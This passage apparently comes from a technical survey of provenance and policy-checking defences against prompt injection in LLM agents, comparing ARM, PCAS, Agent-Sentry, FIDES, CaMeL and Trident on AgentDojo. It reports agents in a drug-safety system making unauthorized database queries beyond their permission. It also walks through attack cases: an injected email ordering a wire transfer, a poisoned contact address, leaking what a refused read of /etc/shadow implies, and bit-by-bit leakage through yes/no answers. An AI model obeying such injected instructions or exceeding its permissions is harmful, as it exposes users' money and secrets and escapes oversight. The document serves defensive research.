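*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) tests how much a search through the whole graph adds to a simpler check. Its system, ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), sits between an ordinary agent and its tools and examines every call. ARM's graph has four kinds of node: tool calls, the data they return, individual fields of that data, and calls that ARM refused. Edges run from a call to its output, from data to any call that uses it as input, and from a field to the record that contains it. A "counterfactual" edge runs from a refused call to the next call the agent attempts.

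Each piece of data has one of five trust levels, from lowest to highest:

1. tool descriptions
2. results from untrusted tools
3. results from trusted tools
4. the user's input
5. system instructions

Tool descriptions, which Costa and colleagues trust, come last here because a malicious server can tamper with them. If τ(u) is the trust level of a piece of data u, the level of a call c is

MinTrust(c) = min τ(u), over all data and fields u among the ancestors of c.

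If c has no such ancestors, it gets the highest level. By default ARM refuses any call whose level is below that of a trusted tool's results. It also refuses any call reachable from a refused call through a counterfactual edge.

For comparison, Chinaei built a "flat" check that accepts an argument if its value appears in the history of tool calls. Both versions also apply the same fixed rules, which block things such as sensitive file paths and text that looks like a password or access key. The experiment consists of three attacks.

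In one example, the agent reads an email that says to wire $50,000 to a certain account. It passes the text to a formatting tool and then tries to email the formatted version to the company's finance department. The flat check finds the formatted text among earlier tool results and allows the agent to send it. ARM follows the dependency graph's edges from the formatted text back to the original email and blocks the message because the original is untrusted.

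Another attack uses a contact record for Alice in which the name is trusted but the email address is `attacker@evil.com`. The flat check finds the address in the history and allows a message to it. ARM has a separate node for the address, marked untrusted, so it blocks the message. ARM would allow a call that used only the name.

The remaining attack extracts information from a refusal. An injected instruction tells the agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux systems store password hashes. Both versions refuse the call. The agent then tries to send an email with the text "shadow file exists", which it has inferred from the refusal. No tool returned this text, so the flat check finds no suspicious origin and allows the email. ARM refuses the email because a counterfactual edge connects it to the refused call. Chinaei calls this causality laundering, and describes a larger version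 in which an attacker tries many files and uses the pattern of refusals to map what a system protects.

ARM stopped all three attacks and the flat check stopped none. This shows that a check needs more than the immediate origin of a value, but the flat check is a very weak baseline. It accepted two values because they appeared in the history, and it also accepted a third that did not. Chinaei says the flat check is deliberately simple and does not represent FIDES or other complete systems. A context label with a trusted-action policy would probably have stopped the password-file attack too, because the injected instruction had already made the context untrusted.

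ARM needed the counterfactual edge because its graph had no edge from the injected instruction to the email. The check takes a list of the data behind each call as input. An interpreter can supply an accurate list, but an ordinary agent's model writes the arguments after reading everything in its context. In the experiment, the scenarios determined the list.

Chinaei wrote the three scenarios by hand and reports no tests on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, so the results don't measure how often ARM refuses legitimate calls. It would probably do so often, because it computes one trust level for the whole call, and an untrusted message body leads to a refusal even if the user named the recipient. The email to the finance department has the same graph as a harmless request to summarize a message and pass it on. Field labels help only if a developer assigns them sensibly. They also cut off some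 history, because the edge runs from the field to its record and a search that starts at a trusted name never reaches the call that looked it up.

The rule about refusals is equally coarse. ARM cannot detect whether a refusal influenced the model, so it treats the next call as suspect, whatever that call does. After refusing a payment, for example, it would also refuse a harmless calendar search. Chinaei acknowledges such false alarms and also expects the rule to miss leaks that take several steps.

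The underlying problem is real, however, and resembles the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop. In both cases, the fact that a call failed gives the agent information. The designer faces a difficult tradeoff, because a clear explanation of the failure can also often help the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

### Writing policies as rules over the graph

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, let developers write their own rules about a call's history. The system, PCAS (FORGE in a later version of the paper), records messages, tool calls and results in a dependency graph. Developers write policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. A policy against leaking secrets to outsiders might contain these rules:

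```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The second rule refers to itself, so x is tainted if it depends on anything tainted, however far back. Similar rules define `HasSecret`. Before each action, the system derives everything that follows from the rules and the graph. If any rule denies the action, the system blocks it. If no rule denies it and at least one allows it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, the system applies a default.

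Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy like this on an agent that summarizes a document and emails the summary. In the attack, the document included a fake compliance audit that told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent protected only by a prompt forbidding such leaks obeyed the document in all five trials. The policy prevented the leak in all five trials, and the agent still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

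A rule can require a particular ancestor instead of forbidding one. In a multi-agent drug-safety system, an agent needed a supervisor's approval to query the FDA's database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. PCAS allowed a query only if an approval for that agent session appeared in the query's history, and there were no unauthorized queries.

The graph is fairly coarse. When a language model writes a message, PCAS makes the message depend on the entire conversation the model has read, so taint spreads exactly as it does with a context label. To judge arguments separately, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy for AgentDojo that looks for the arguments' values in trusted places. If the conversation is tainted, a destination must appear in the user's request or in a list of known destinations. A call that leaves its destination field empty also fails,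 because it would otherwise pass with no value to check.

The policy also checks whether the user wanted this kind of effect. For example, a request to read a file does not authorize the agent to delete one. If the user did ask for a deletion, the policy checks the target too. A request to delete the largest file does not name the file, so the system finds the largest one in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. This check alone is not safe, because after deleting the largest file, an agent could list the files again and delete the new largest one. A search that returned only the attacker's chosen file would also make that file the largest in the list. A second rule therefore refuses the deletion if any listing in the conversation has a different largest file.

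Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with one that refuses consequential calls whenever the context is untrusted, as FIDES does. Both policies ran on the same GPT-4o agent, with the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results. They tested each policy five times on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and 949 attack cases.

| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks counted as successful |
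|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| judges the context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| judges each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Judging arguments separately nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with about the same security. The comparison covers only the policies, not the complete FIDES planner, which would have kept its context trusted for longer by hiding untrusted data in variables. Some of the argument rules are also written for quite specific requests, so another application would need its own rules.

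Checking whether a value appears in the user's request is weaker than tracking where the value came from. If the request mentions both Ana and Ben, either name passes the check as a destination, so an injection could swap one for the other. An interpreter would detect that the attacker's text had determined the choice if it tracked lookups and conditions.

The guarantee also requires that every relevant action go through the monitor and that the graph record every relevant event. Code that opens its own network connection, for instance, escapes the check. When both conditions hold, PCAS enforces the policy it is given, even if that policy is wrong.

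Because correct policies are hard to write, Palumbo and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them. They had a model translate an airline's customer service rules into Datalog, and revised each translation until it agreed with a model acting as judge on every recorded decision. On three other tasks, five translated policies scored 0.89 on average, while the human-written policy scored 1.00. Most of the failures came from one task, in which translated policies blocked a legitimate cancellation. One of these policies applied a condition to all cancellations that was meant only for those covered by insurance. The same model served as translator and judge, so this check would have missed any rule it misread in the same way in both roles.

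PCAS gives the agent reasons for its refusals. In the drug-safety system, the message includes the blocked address and the approval the agent needs to get. This helps the agent recover, but Chinaei warns about this kind of feedback. The risk is small when the rule is public, as it is here, and greater when the refusal depends on a secret.

### Learning which calls are normal

*Agent-Sentry* replaces most hand-written rules with patterns from earlier runs. It examines each action in up to three stages:

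1. A classifier looks at the provenance graph and labels the action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous action, the system looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if they are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. If that does not settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted data.

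The classifier has two versions. One is a trained model that combines 100 small decision trees and uses 17 features, including how many arguments come from untrusted sources. The other combines 11 hand-written tests, such as whether every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request.

A list of known values must also record where each value came from. In one test environment, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list without origins must either include the address and allow the attack, or omit it and break the legitimate tasks. *Agent-Sentry* detects that the address came from untrusted data in the attack, passes the case to the language model, and blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

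The graph is less reliable than one built by an interpreter, because the agent's own model reports where each argument came from. An injection that controls the model could make it report a false source. *Agent-Sentry* checks whether the claimed source contains the value and whether the value appears in any untrusted text. These checks work well for a copied address, but not for a number the model has calculated, such as 450.

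The system's developers measured how many legitimate runs it allowed and how many successful attacks it blocked. They used their own collection of 5,380 recorded runs and 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark with GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks.

| Runs | Classifier | Tested on | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own collection | trained model | new runs | 96.4% | 96.8% |
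| own collection | hand-made tests | new runs | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | trained model | new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | hand-made tests | new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | hand-made tests | the runs used to build the rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the last row, which are the least informative about new tasks. The developers argue that the comparison is fair because people write the other systems' policies with the whole benchmark in view. The trained model did worse on AgentDojo and AgentDyn partly because it had only 126 legitimate runs to learn from.

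The two collections also contain different kinds of request. In AgentDojo, a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a file without stating the account number, amount or reference. The developers' own requests usually state at least one of the sensitive details. When a system trained only on the developers' collection was run on AgentDojo's tasks, the share of legitimate runs it allowed fell to 64.4% with the trained model and 79.1% with the hand-made tests. In the graph, a legitimate task that takes all its details from an untrusted file looks much like an attack, and training a model to separate the two does not remove that ambiguity.

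For these cases *Agent-Sentry* relies on its language model, which looks for signs that a value comes from an instruction rather than ordinary content. If someone has added "use this account instead" to the end of a bill, the model should block the payment. A fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one contains no such instruction, and *Agent-Sentry* reports that the system will not reliably stop this attack. A transitive check would refuse the account number in both attacks, but it would also refuse one from a real invoice.

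### What a correct check still lets through

A check can work as intended and still let an attacker cause harm through content the policy permits. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of three emails. The call passes because the user named the manager, the planner model never read the emails, and the policy accepts an untrusted message. But one of the emails could have made the quarantined model leave out a missed deadline or report that a supplier had already been paid. The manager then gets a false summary from a colleague's account and may act on it.

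Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted as well, but that would forbid the task altogether. A dangerous link in the text poses the same problem. If the recipient is another agent, the permitted message can also carry a further injection to it.

Policies that accept any permitted flow give attackers more options. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent with an untrusted context could still send Slack messages if they contained no web addresses and every recipient was allowed to know what they revealed. AgentDojo counted some of these messages as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues did not, because the policy allowed them. That is a reasonable way to test whether the enforcement works, but a user whose agent sends an attacker's message to colleagues would probably still consider it an attack.

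An attacker may also succeed by steering the agent's choice among trusted options. In one AgentDojo travel task, the user asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a certain price for certain dates. The injection told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking, so the policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for individual arguments allowed it in three runs. A rule that compared prices and ratings would have caught it, but someone would have had to anticipate that request.

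Most of these systems check tool calls but not the agent's answer to the user. When the user's request was repeated, every attack that still had a real effect under Palumbo and colleagues' two policies worked through the answer, with an injected hotel review getting the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel. *Agent-Sentry* likewise leaves out attacks that change only the agent's text, such as a false summary or a phishing link. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, though their design lets a developer check them too. Any useful answer to a question about a stranger's email is untrusted, so such a check could do little more than block the answer or warn the user where the information came from.

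## How many attacks and how many legitimate tasks does the check stop?

In the FIDES tests by Costa and colleagues, policy checks reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero. The same checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. How well either result applies to a real agent depends on how the team labelled the data, which calls the policies restricted and what counted as an attack.

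### The FIDES experiment

The tests used the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo's four suites (40 office, 20 travel, 16 banking and 21 Slack). To measure security, Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack in the same suite, using 36 attacker goals in all. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions to call them in a certain order. The team averaged all results over five runs. The main model was GPT-4o, and the team repeated the task-completion tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced both.

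AgentDojo does not say which data is trustworthy, so the team distrusted only the fields that at least one of its attacks used.

The FIDES evaluation covers three planners, each with and without policy checks, as well as AgentDojo's tool filter. The basic planner is an ordinary agent loop in which the model reads everything. The variable-passing planner hides untrusted data in variables and can never read them. The FIDES planner also hides untrusted data in variables, but it can read a variable or query a quarantined model about its contents. The tool filter uses a model to choose the necessary tools before the task starts and removes the rest.

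| Planner | Successful attacks, as AgentDojo counts them | After manual corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 | 152 |
| Tool filter | 25 | 20 |
| FIDES, no checks | 23 | 21 |
| Variable passing, no checks | 12 | 0 |
| Basic, with checks | 20 | 0 |
| Variable passing, with checks | 14 | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 3 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues do not give the number of attempts. Banking has 144 pairs of task and attack and Slack has 105, so if they ran every pair, 48 of the banking attacks (33%) and 60 of the Slack attacks (57%) succeeded against the basic planner.

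### What the manual corrections removed

Without the corrections, no planner with checks would have reached zero. Costa and colleagues inspected every success that AgentDojo reported and discounted three kinds.

The first kind is a scoring error. One Slack attack tries to make the agent invite an outsider to the workspace, and AgentDojo counts the attack as successful once the agent requests the call, even if the policy then blocks it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) found the same flaw when they ran the FIDES policy on their own system, as they report in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the later version of their paper on PCAS. In every Slack run that AgentDojo scored as a successful attack, their monitor had blocked all the calls the attacker wanted.

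The second kind is an action that the policy permits. In one travel attack, the agent creates a calendar event with no participants, which reveals nothing to anyone. The policy also permits some Slack messages. The third kind changes only the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit.

Only the first correction fixes a mistake in the benchmark. The other two stop counting effects that the policies were not meant to prevent, so the zero means that no attack broke a policy.

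The labels also made the test easier. The team derived them from the attacks, so every attack started in a field already labeled untrusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test didn't measure how often a developer would mistakenly trust a field that an attacker can write to.

Much of the protection came from hiding data from the planner, before any check ran. FIDES without checks let through 21 attacks instead of 152, and the variable-passing planner let through none after the corrections. Similarly, when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking suite, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with its policy checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Most of AgentDojo's attacks instruct the agent to do something new, and a planner model that never reads the instruction cannot follow it. Attacks that plant a false value, such as a wrong address for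 Bob, would test the check on arguments much better.

### Completed tasks in each suite

With GPT-4o and no attacks, the planners completed these percentages of the user tasks:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

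The checks lowered the basic planner's task completion rate by 61 percentage points in banking and 73 in Slack. They lowered FIDES's rate by only 4.5 points in the office suite, 9 in travel, 12.5 in banking and 16.2 in Slack. With checks on, FIDES's completion rate averaged 8 points higher than the basic planner's across the four suites.

The small losses for FIDES are a little misleading because they leave out the tasks that fail because data is hidden in variables. In banking, FIDES completed only 65.0% of the tasks even without checks, since GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES lowers task completion from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking, and from 84% to 50% on average over the four suites.

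FIDES compares more favorably with the unprotected basic planner when the agents are under attack, because attacks also disrupt the user's task. The basic planner completed 62.8% of the office tasks and 67.6% of the Slack tasks under attack, while FIDES with checks completed 64.0% and 41.9%.

Defences that do not track data lose fewer tasks. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the agent completed 73.4% of harmless tasks with the tool filter and 33.2% with the FIDES policy. The tool filter let through 3.1% of attacks, and FIDES let through 0.6%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites better results for Progent, which applies fixed rules to tool names and arguments. Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. But a tool filter cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs, such as a payment to the wrong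 account in a task that involves a payment. A fixed rule can stop such an attack only if someone wrote the right condition in advance.

### Which tasks depend on data?

Most of the differences between suites come from how often the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a fixed sequence of tool calls can complete it whatever the data contains, and data-dependent if not. Let D be the set of possible contents of the user's mailbox, files and other data, and let A(d) be the set of all action sequences that complete the task when the contents are d, leaving out queries to models. A task is then data-independent if

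⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Forwarding three emails is a data-independent task because the agent can pass them along without reading them. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to read the text.

The team sorted all 97 tasks by hand. The table gives the share of each kind and, below it, the share that FIDES completed with checks on.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
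|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| All data-independent tasks | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Completed by FIDES with GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Completed by FIDES with o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

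Costa and colleagues expect FIDES with a perfect model to complete every data-independent task under their policies, so the fourth row is a rough ceiling. It is only rough because a data-dependent task can still succeed if the agent needs no restricted call after opening the data.

In the banking and Slack suites, FIDES comes close to this ceiling even with GPT-4o and nearly reaches it with o1, so a more capable model would not help much. More than 40% of the tasks in these suites require a decision based on data, and the policy blocks most of them. In the office and travel suites, the ceiling is at least 90% and FIDES stays far below it, so the planner must cause most of the failures there.

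The basic planner loses more tasks to the checks because any untrusted data it reads taints its whole context. With checks on, it completed 6 of 16 banking tasks (37.5%), and the figure was the same with GPT-4o, with o1 and under attack.

The travel tasks are different because reading untrusted data doesn't matter unless a restricted call follows. Every travel task involves such data, mostly reviews and ratings, but many then use only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no secret gets out, such as those for sending an email or creating a calendar event. No travel task reveals a secret, so the basic planner loses no tasks to the check. Its rise from 70% to 73% is within the variation between runs. FIDES gains nothing from a trusted context here and still has to work through variables and a quarantined model, which GPT-4o did poorly. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised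 FIDES with checks from 41% to 68%.

### Why a legitimate task fails

The policy is meant to block some legitimate tasks. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. Once FIDES reads the file, its context is untrusted and the policy blocks the change. Garby and colleagues give another example, in which a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. An attacker who controlled the file or the website could take the money. The user may be willing to accept that risk, but no label can express that choice.

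Over-tainting blocks calls that an attacker could hardly have influenced. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. A basic planner with checks fails because it has to read the untrusted channel names before it adds her. The variable-passing planner succeeds because it reads only the number of messages in each channel, picks an empty one, and passes that channel's hidden name to the tool. A stranger could still change the choice by posting in the empty channel, but the labels used in this test don't account for that.

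Palumbo and colleagues' comparison of two policies shows that over-tainting can stop harmless tasks. An ordinary agent completed fewer harmless tasks under the FIDES policy, which judges the agent's whole context, and switching to rules for each argument recovered more than half of that loss. Each policy was tested on 485 harmless runs. The FIDES policy refused at least one call in 287 runs, and the agent still completed the task in only 10 of them. The argument rules refused at least one call in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of them.

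Planner mistakes are the remaining cause. In one office task, the user asks for a link to reset a password, and the mailbox contains both a genuine email and one from a suspicious sender. FIDES returned the wrong link because its planner model could not tell which sender was trusted. GPT-4o also mixed up variable names and sometimes made its own context untrusted by fetching a list it did not need. Costa and colleagues say most of FIDES's failures were intended. That fits the results in the banking and Slack suites, but the ceilings suggest that planner mistakes were the larger problem in the office and travel suites.

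Some of the tasks counted as completed are doubtful too. The variable-passing planner can't read reviews, yet with GPT-4o it sometimes recommended the right hotel by guessing. In a banking task about the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only payment dated 1 January. In another task, the agent is told to pay a bill as it did last month but isn't given enough details, and an agent that does nothing passes. The planner completed 43% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o but only 2% with o1, possibly because o1 more often followed the instruction to stop if it needed to see hidden data.

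### Why do CaMeL's completion rates differ?

Later accounts of CaMeL differ on what share of AgentDojo tasks it completes. Tallam and Miller put it at 67% in July 2025. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* both give 77%, and Aktagon's *CaMeL* also gives 84% for an agent without a defence. None explains the difference. The two accounts that give 77% are the later ones, so the CaMeL team probably revised its results in between.

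Researchers who ran CaMeL themselves got much lower numbers. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran the released code on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentArmor, measured 48%. Two other groups tested single suites with the policy checks on and off:

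| Source | Tasks | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller | all suites | 67% | not given |
| Aktagon | all suites | 77% | not given |
| *SecureClaw* | all suites | 29.9% | not given |
| Garby and colleagues | banking | 37.5% | 66.7% to 70.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Slack | 19% to 29% | 62% to 81% |

The single-suite results are hard to reconcile with 77%. At best, CaMeL with checks completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 6 of the 21 Slack tasks. Even if it completed all 60 office and travel tasks, it would reach only 72 of 97, or 74%. The 77% must therefore come from a different set-up, perhaps with another model, other policies or another way of counting refused calls. The reruns are probably the better guide for a developer who intends to enforce CaMeL's policies. However, *SecureClaw*'s figure may be too low, because its team had to connect CaMeL to the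 benchmark through an adapter, which could have made some tasks fail.

Tallam and Miller blame many of CaMeL's failures on treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. The reruns partly support this claim because most of the loss disappears when the checks are off, but they don't show how many of the blocked calls were safe.

### Do better models shrink the loss?

Better models have reduced the planner's mistakes but not the number of tasks that the policy forbids. This was already visible in the move from GPT-4o to o1. The gap between FIDES with checks and an unprotected basic planner on the same model shrank from 46 points to 40 in banking and from 16 to 5.5 in the office suite. But the loss caused by the checks themselves grew from 12.5 points to 22.6 in banking and from 16.2 to 24.7 in Slack. Without checks, o1 completed many more tasks than GPT-4o, and the checks then blocked some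 of them.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* extends the comparison to models up to GPT-5. It also tests Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner model is given the labels and policies and has to justify opening a variable. The table shows the percentage of all AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without asking for approval. The agent in the first column had no check and could make any call.

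| Model | Basic, unchecked | Basic, with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

The basic planner with checks gained little from GPT-5, and FIDES gained about 7 points over GPT-4o. Prudentia gained 30 and caught up with the unchecked agent. The better model helped most when it knew which calls the policy would refuse and could plan around them. By Costa and colleagues' classification, about 79% of all AgentDojo tasks are data-independent, so Prudentia is already near the limit for an agent that asks nobody. (The paper objects to this kind of comparison, because real agents without such checks often ask a person to approve their actions.)

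Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on the Slack suite, where many tasks are data-dependent. These are more recent runs than the ones Garby and colleagues cite. The figures are tasks completed out of 21, with no attacks:

| Model | CaMeL, no checks | CaMeL, with checks | Haskell system, no checks | Haskell system, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
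| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

CaMeL still lost 9 to 12 tasks to the checks. The Haskell system lost fewer, 6 to 8, partly because its agents can read some data and then write a new program. With only 21 tasks and one attempt at each, differences of one or two tasks mean little, but the loss from the checks is large for every model. Stronger models have appeared since, but the same rules would still apply to a stronger planner.

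Zhou and colleagues also ran CaMeL in its ordinary setting and in strict mode, and no result differed by more than 4% between the two. Tracking conditions therefore made little difference to the results in this suite. One likely reason is that the ordinary setting already blocks most of the calls that strict mode would catch.

Newer models have changed the attack results more. All four models resisted all 105 standard Slack attacks in both systems, even with the checks off, so the standard test can no longer show any benefit from checking. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case in their Haskell system. Whenever a model that reads data for the agent received an injected instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text. Over seven rounds of the 105 attacks, 16% to 42% succeeded without checks, depending on the model.

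With checks, no attack succeeded in 2,940 runs. AgentDojo had counted 29 of these runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed each one and found no violation. In the same simulation, the agents completed 67% to 76% of the user's tasks without checks and 40% to 48% with them.

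## How can the rules be loosened, and what does each exception give up?

A developer can recover some of the blocked tasks by letting through certain untrusted values, such as those too short to hold an instruction or those that match an entry on an approved list. Each exception leaves an attacker some influence, and the amount depends on what the agent does with the value.

### Answers too short to hold an instruction

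Many tasks need very little information from the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. In the FIDES design described by Costa and colleagues, the planner model could query the quarantined model about whether there is a meeting request, and the software would restrict the answer to "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", the planner uses the quarantined model to extract the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

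Under the ordinary rules, reading even this one word would make the planner's context untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore add a type to each label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ) of a security label and a type. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

yes/no ⊑ one item from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can accept a calendar event that depends on an untrusted yes/no value and refuse one that depends on untrusted free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly lets a quarantined agent pass on restricted types, such as a choice from a fixed list, but no free text. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates for FIDES don't show how many more tasks an agent could complete with this exception.

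The type limits each answer but not the number of answers. A value with n possible settings carries log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer carries one bit. Forty of them carry 40 bits and can distinguish 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, cases. That is enough for five 8-bit characters. It is also enough for a ten-digit account number, which needs 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33.2 bits. The labels do not reveal the accumulation, because joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label:

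(untrusted, yes/no) ⊔ (untrusted, yes/no) = (untrusted, yes/no).

To rebuild an account number this way, the planner would have to ask about it bit by bit, and nothing would prompt a planner that receives only the user's request to do that. The risk is greater if the planner chooses each question after receiving the previous answer, because the answers can then influence later questions.

*Trident* (2026) puts a limit on the total. Its monitor, which is ordinary software, charges every restricted answer to an influence budget β before the planner sees it:

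| What the planner asks for | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 |
| one of k categories | log₂ k |
| one of n candidates, or none | log₂(n + 1) |
| a count from 0 to N | log₂(N + 1) |
| text that stays hidden in a variable | 0 |

In the paper's main example, a caterer has emailed an invoice, and the planner runs two queries on the email. The first checks whether it contains an invoice, which counts as 1 bit, and the second identifies which of three known vendors sent it, which counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The email can therefore produce six different pairs of answers. Each report that a query or call succeeded or failed uses one bit of a separate feedback budget, σ, if the outcome could depend on hidden data. CaMeL's retry loop, which can leak a secret one bit at a time, has no such limit.

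If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices are fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) traces. A trace records the planner's proposals, the replies it received and the calls the agent made. When the budgets β and σ are both zero, every attack leads to the same trace. The researchers checked the proof in Lean.

The bound limits the number of possible outcomes but does not measure how harmful they are. A single bit lets the attacker choose between two traces, one of which may include a payment. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that one bit can be enough to steer a planner into the branch the attacker wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise notes that an injection can still make the quarantined model's answer wrong.

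A wrong answer matters less when the attacker could have achieved the same result without it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a file that tricks a model into marking it as an invoice. The attacker gains little, because a real invoice would have had the same effect. This reasoning is weaker when one answer covers data from several people. If the agent asks whether anyone in a batch of emails objects to a plan, one hostile email can make the model overlook everyone else's objections. Asking about each email separately uses more bits, but each sender can then influence only the answer about their own email.

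### Lists of approved values

In *Trident*'s example, the user's manager has forwarded the caterer's email, and the user tells the agent to take care of what it asks for and pay from the team account. An injected line claims that the caterer's bank details have changed. The agent cannot know the payee before it opens the email, so a rule written in advance has to leave a gap for it:

*Permit one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record on file.*

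The quarantined model picks one of the three vendors, and the agent looks up that vendor's record. The monitor takes θ from the record and never uses the account number in the email. No trusted record contains the amount, so it has to come from the email, and the rule can only cap it.

An attacker can still make the agent pay the wrong one of the three vendors or overpay, up to the cap. The money would at least go to a business the company already deals with, but if that vendor sent the inflated invoice, only the cap limits the loss. A user who writes "at most $2,500" in the request can lower the cap for that task. The rule also has to limit the number of payments, because several payments under the cap can together exceed it.

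A long list gives an attacker more choice: about nine bits for a contact book with 500 entries, so a message meant for Bob could go to any of the other contacts. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, and a legitimate new vendor fails the check until an administrator adds it.

The researchers tested *Trident* on a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted data. Under attack, it completed 54% to 74% of them, depending on the model, and no tested attack succeeded when a person could review calls. The researchers set both budgets too high to take effect and tried smaller ones only by replaying the runs. The completion rates therefore reflect the effect of the rules and restricted answers, but not of a tight limit on bits.

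### Separate labels for the fields of a record

An email's body is untrusted, but some of its other fields may be safe to label as more trusted. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address using DMARC, a standard for detecting forged senders, and that outsiders cannot tamper with some system timestamps. A planner model that can read these fields can sort emails by date or find the manager's messages and still have a trusted context. Labeling fields separately can also make a check stricter. For example, Chinaei's monitor blocked a message to a contact whose name was trusted but whose address was not.

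A field can be authentic and still come from a record that an attacker caused the agent to select. Suppose the user asks for a reply to whoever wrote about the offsite. A stranger can send an email that mentions the offsite, and the search returns it with the stranger's real address. *Trident* therefore keeps the sender's address untrusted after a search through message bodies. The planner can see the address only after the monitor has accounted for the information revealed by which email the search selected.

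Developers also have to decide whether a label describes who wrote a field or who can influence it. Seip and colleagues chose influence for SA-CUA, a system that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It hides every untrusted part of the screen from the planner model, and it treats a part as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This rule hides even the number of open issues in a software project, although a number can hardly contain an injection.

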